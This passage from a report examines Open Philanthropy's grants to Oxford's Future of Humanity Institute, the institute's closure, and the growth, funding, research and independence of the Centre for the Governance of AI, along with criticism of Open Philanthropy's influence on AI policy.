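Open Philanthropy kept recommending grants to FHI throughout these difficulties. In February 2020 it recommended $939,263 for doctoral posts (*Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*). In May 2020 it recommended two grants, together worth $1,586,224, for hiring future scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*). In 2021 it recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers.

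A panel called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support replaced the individual grant investigator for all three grants. Open Philanthropy said it set the amounts by combining the committee members' judgements. It did not publish those judgements or say whether the committee had discussed the money left over from 2018.

The overlap has reasonable explanations. The doctoral grant and the first grant for scholars came several months before the freeze, when FHI could still expect to use them. They also had different purposes from much of the older money. The 2018 award was meant to cover the scholars programme only until 2021, so a scholar who started in late 2020 would need a salary beyond that date. Uncommitted money for biosecurity or AI governance staff would not have helped unless Open Philanthropy changed what that money was for. The Faculty did not have to hire doctoral students,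 so scholarships were an easier way to bring in new people.

Open Philanthropy recommended the 2021 grant via the University of Oxford even though FHI was under a freeze that covered fundraising and, according to Ough, new research scholars. FHI may have negotiated an exception, or the grant may have supported scholars who were already there. Open Philanthropy did not explain this, and neither Sandberg nor Ough reports how much of the money FHI spent.

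Other support bypassed the Faculty. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, an outside charity that houses effective altruism projects. It did not mention the committee in connection with this grant. This route was probably attractive because an outside charity could pay for help without waiting for the Faculty to make an appointment. FHI's supporters had already set up a second channel. According to Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation*, a charity of that name registered in November 2020, partly to support the institute's work.

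During the pandemic, FHI had moved to Trajan House, an office on the outskirts of Oxford shared with effective altruism organisations. The last large sum was for office space. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records £1.5 million in December 2022 for space used by FHI and several other groups. By then FHI had lost many of the people who might have worked there, and its AI governance group had left the university in 2021.

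### Closure

To save the institute, FHI's senior staff considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research, moving FHI to an Oxford college or the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued the connection with Oxford.

After learning that someone else was about to release a racist email he had written in 1996, Bostrom published it himself in January 2023, with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology was sincere, and he returned to work. Bostrom says the university later assured him that the email played no part in the decision to close FHI.

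In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

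## The grants and the growth of the Centre for the Governance of AI

GovAI, the AI governance group that both FHI grants helped fund, left Oxford in 2021, almost three years before FHI closed. By the end of 2025, GovAI had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance as the norms, laws, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. Those institutions include companies as well as governments. Researchers in the field ask, for example, how governments should regulate AI developers, what might stop rival countries from cutting corners, and who should share in the profits.

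Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. It often could not tell which policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy used a calculation to explain why this uncertainty mattered. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, and cited its grants to GovAI as an example.

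### From Yale to Oxford

The political scientist Allan Dafoe led the group from when it began at Yale University in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group. He joined FHI in 2017 to establish the Governance of AI Program. In 2018 the programme renamed itself the Centre for the Governance of AI, partly to signal its growth and its plans to grow further.

Sources give three founding dates for GovAI. On its website, the organisation now dates its founding to Yale in 2016. Sandberg dates the launch of the programme at FHI to 2017. When GovAI's staff announced their departure from Oxford, they gave 2018 and put the two predecessors in a footnote. The choice of date affects how much credit the FHI grants seem to deserve. The 2018 date makes GovAI look like a product of FHI and its money, but if it began in 2016, it existed before Open Philanthropy recommended either grant.

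### Who paid for it

By the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had supported the work with at least five grants, three of them specifically for Dafoe's research or for GovAI.

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale totalling $299,320. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and for Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance while working in Oxford. The gifts helped to bring Dafoe to FHI and were separate from the 2017 general-support grant, which helped to fund the programme he directed there.

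In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended £323,646 to Oxford so that Dafoe could continue the same research at FHI. Beckstead was again the grant investigator. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI through an outside charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. GovAI planned to use the money for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The senior visitors were probably Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager, whom GovAI welcomed that year.

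Open Philanthropy has published a rough guess at the share of each of the two FHI grants that supported AI governance, but not how much of the money went to GovAI.

| Grant | Amount | Estimated share for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, general support (2017) | $1,995,425 | Under 35% |
| Yale, for Dafoe's research (2017) | $299,320 | Over 90% |
| Oxford, for Dafoe's research (2018) | $429,770 | Over 90% |
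| FHI, work on global catastrophic risks (2018) | $12,250,810 committed | Under 35% |
| GovAI, general support (2020) | $450,000 | Over 90% |

The three smaller grants total about $1.18 million. If 35% of the two FHI grants had gone to AI governance, that would have added just under $5 million. This is an upper limit, and the true figure could be much lower. Open Philanthropy called the percentages "just guesses" and chose the 35% and 90% cutoffs for convenience. The percentages also cover all of FHI's AI governance work, including any outside Dafoe's team, and FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 award. The FHI grants may well have given GovAI more than the three smaller grants did, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

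GovAI had other funders too. In its annual report for 2018, it listed $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, on which it collaborated with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Together these exceeded Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift for Dafoe's research. GovAI also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and, in 2020, the European Research Council. But in the 2019 report GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy "especially", which suggests that Open Philanthropy was its most important funder.

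### Growth at Oxford

GovAI had five core researchers in 2018, seven in 2019 and nine in 2020. Its network of affiliates and collaborators grew from 16 in 2019 to 21 in 2020. Many of them had jobs elsewhere, so the network extended GovAI's reach beyond its own staff. GovAI reported 15 academic publications for 2020, up from nine in 2019.

In 2019 the group launched a fellowship for people who wanted to enter the field, and more than 250 applied for five places. Many of the applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the response suggests that the group was not small for lack of interest.

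The 2018 award probably helped GovAI grow. Recruiting and retaining GovAI staff was one of the award's largest purposes, and the core team nearly doubled over the next two years. The award also helped indirectly. Ben Garfinkel and Remco Zwetsloot joined GovAI as doctoral scholars in 2019, probably on the FHI scholarships that the award was meant to fund. Carina Prunkl and Max Daniel, both in the Research Scholars Programme, became GovAI affiliates the same year. FHI also provided offices and administrative staff.

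It is hard to say how many researchers the two FHI grants added. Dafoe's team already existed, had its own funding and worked on a subject that was attracting more attention every year. It might have grown at Yale or another university. The grants most likely made it larger and more secure than it would otherwise have been, and placed it among colleagues who shared its interest in the long-term effects of AI.

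### What the researchers produced

GovAI's first widely read report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, came out of a workshop that FHI held in 2017. Miles Brundage and colleagues from several institutions examined how criminals, governments and others might use AI to cause harm, and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and limit the damage. More than 50 news outlets covered it. The report appeared in February 2018, five months before Open Philanthropy recommended the larger award to FHI, so the award cannot have paid for it.

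Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* followed in March 2018. Ding compared China's plans for AI with its earlier science and technology plans, and built an index of what a country needs to develop AI, such as hardware, data and skilled researchers. China's score was about half that of the United States. Sandberg credits the report with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between the two countries. It also led to a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, which had more than 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019.

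Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) mainly set out the questions that might decide how advanced AI turns out, and pointed newcomers to existing work on them. Sandberg, a colleague, writes that the agenda and the new programme gave the field "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". That description is generous, but a shared list of problems was useful in a field with so few specialists.

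In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe asked whether attackers or defenders benefit when both sides invest more in a conflict. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later. With software, for instance, a little more searching lets attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. If both sides search very thoroughly, defenders find and fix most of the flaws before attackers can use them. So a technology that makes flaws easier to find could make computers less secure for a time and more secure afterwards.

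The windfall clause was GovAI's best-known policy proposal. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if they ever capture an extremely large share of the world economy. A company might agree early because it is unlikely to make that much money, so the promise costs it little. But a company that became so powerful might not keep its word. In a 2019 report on a related problem, O'Keefe warned that rapid change could make earlier agreements useless or even harmful, and suggested legal tools to deal with this. According to GovAI, the proposal for a windfall clause inspired the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits.

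GovAI also gave FHI more of the policy experience that Open Philanthropy had found lacking in 2017. Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Ding and Helen Toner, who was also associated with GovAI, testified to the US Congress about AI in China. The group responded to official consultations on American technical standards and the European Union's plans for AI. Officials were willing to listen, but these activities don't show that they changed policy as a result.

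### Why GovAI left Oxford

GovAI's staff and Sandberg give different explanations for the departure. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the staff wrote that Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind. The university told them that Dafoe could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on the dual appointment. They decided to set up an independent nonprofit instead. Sandberg writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administration had imposed.

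The DeepMind job explains why GovAI left when it did, and the restrictions help explain why it chose independence over finding another director or another home within Oxford. The staff wrote that they had already considered creating a nonprofit, particularly because it would have much lower administrative overhead and could expand its activities, and that most of GovAI's members now worked outside Oxford. The Faculty's hiring freeze had also begun by then, so GovAI had little reason to stay if it wanted to recruit.

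It is less clear what would have happened without the DeepMind job. By the staff's account, GovAI might have stayed if the university had allowed the dual appointment. Sandberg's account suggests that it wanted to leave anyway. The staff wrote at the time and gave more detail, but they still needed the university's approval for several colleagues to take part in the new organisation, so they had reason to be tactful. Sandberg wrote after Oxford had closed FHI and had more reason to blame the Faculty.

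Dafoe's new job also raised a concern about conflicts of interest. A commenter on the announcement asked how an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, since new rules might affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. A GovAI representative replied that the group would keep studying regulation and that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions. GovAI later published a conflict-of-interest policy. By the time it relaunched, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president, with an advisory role.

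### GovAI as an independent organisation

GovAI did not move far at first. It relaunched in the building it had shared with FHI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism temporarily provided its legal and financial structure. Open Philanthropy remained a major funder. According to Open Philanthropy's list of grants, its support included:

- $2,537,600 in 2021 to develop the field
- $3 million in 2023 for general support
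- $2.5 million in 2024 for general support, and another $1 million that November
- about $3.4 million in February 2025, mostly for general support

Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a further $2.8 million, after another grant in May. No later grant appears to be public. Even without the May grant, Open Philanthropy has recommended more than $15 million for GovAI since the centre left Oxford, more than it committed to FHI under the 2018 award.

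In its latest annual report, GovAI (2026) reported expenses of $11.9 million for 2025, almost double the previous year's. The grants from February and June 2025 would cover just over half of that, although some of the money may have been for later years. GovAI therefore still depended on Open Philanthropy, as FHI had, though its other funders in 2025 included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

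GovAI's staff rose from about 30 to 40 during 2025, and six more people were due to join in January 2026. It moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025 and now also has an office in Washington. It received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships that year and took either 74 or 81 fellows; the report gives both figures. GovAI found that about 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

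This growth makes Sandberg's complaint about the Faculty more plausible, because Open Philanthropy's money could now pay for staff whom GovAI hired itself. But interest in AI also rose greatly after 2021, so GovAI would probably have found it easier to raise money and recruit wherever it was. Oxford also kept working on AI governance, and Open Philanthropy has recommended $5.4 million to the university for its AI Governance Initiative, where Toby Ord, formerly of FHI, now works.

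Several of GovAI's early members now hold influential positions. Garfinkel is its executive director. GovAI hired two project managers in 2018, Markus Anderljung and Jade Leung. Anderljung now directs its policy and research, and Leung became the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute. Ding is an assistant professor at George Washington University, and Toner is interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Ding and Toner sit on GovAI's board with Ord and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator.

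### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

The best-known criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy concerns other organisations more than GovAI. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit whose co-founder and director was Remco Zwetsloot, the former GovAI doctoral scholar.

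Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for a licensing system that only the largest AI companies could satisfy. Those companies included OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that the influence was "all kind of hidden". Fortune (2023) called it covert in its summary, which overstates the case because Politico found many of the fellows' positions on Horizon's own website.

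Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that it had not played an active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Zwetsloot said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term risks. These replies are only partly reassuring, because Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in 2022, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that the programme valued ideological diversity.

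A similar concern could apply to GovAI, which advises governments and AI companies while relying heavily on one funder. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and had earlier been seconded to the British Cabinet Office. GovAI's first advisory board after it left Oxford included Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy.

There is some evidence that GovAI's researchers could disagree with their funder. In 2019 and 2020 Garfinkel examined the classic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe and concluded that they often relied on vague concepts and simplified thought experiments. GovAI shared many of his internal papers on these arguments with Open Philanthropy, which continued to fund the group after he became its director. But Garfinkel still considered work on AI safety and governance very valuable, so his case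 does not show how Open Philanthropy would treat a grantee that rejected its priorities altogether.
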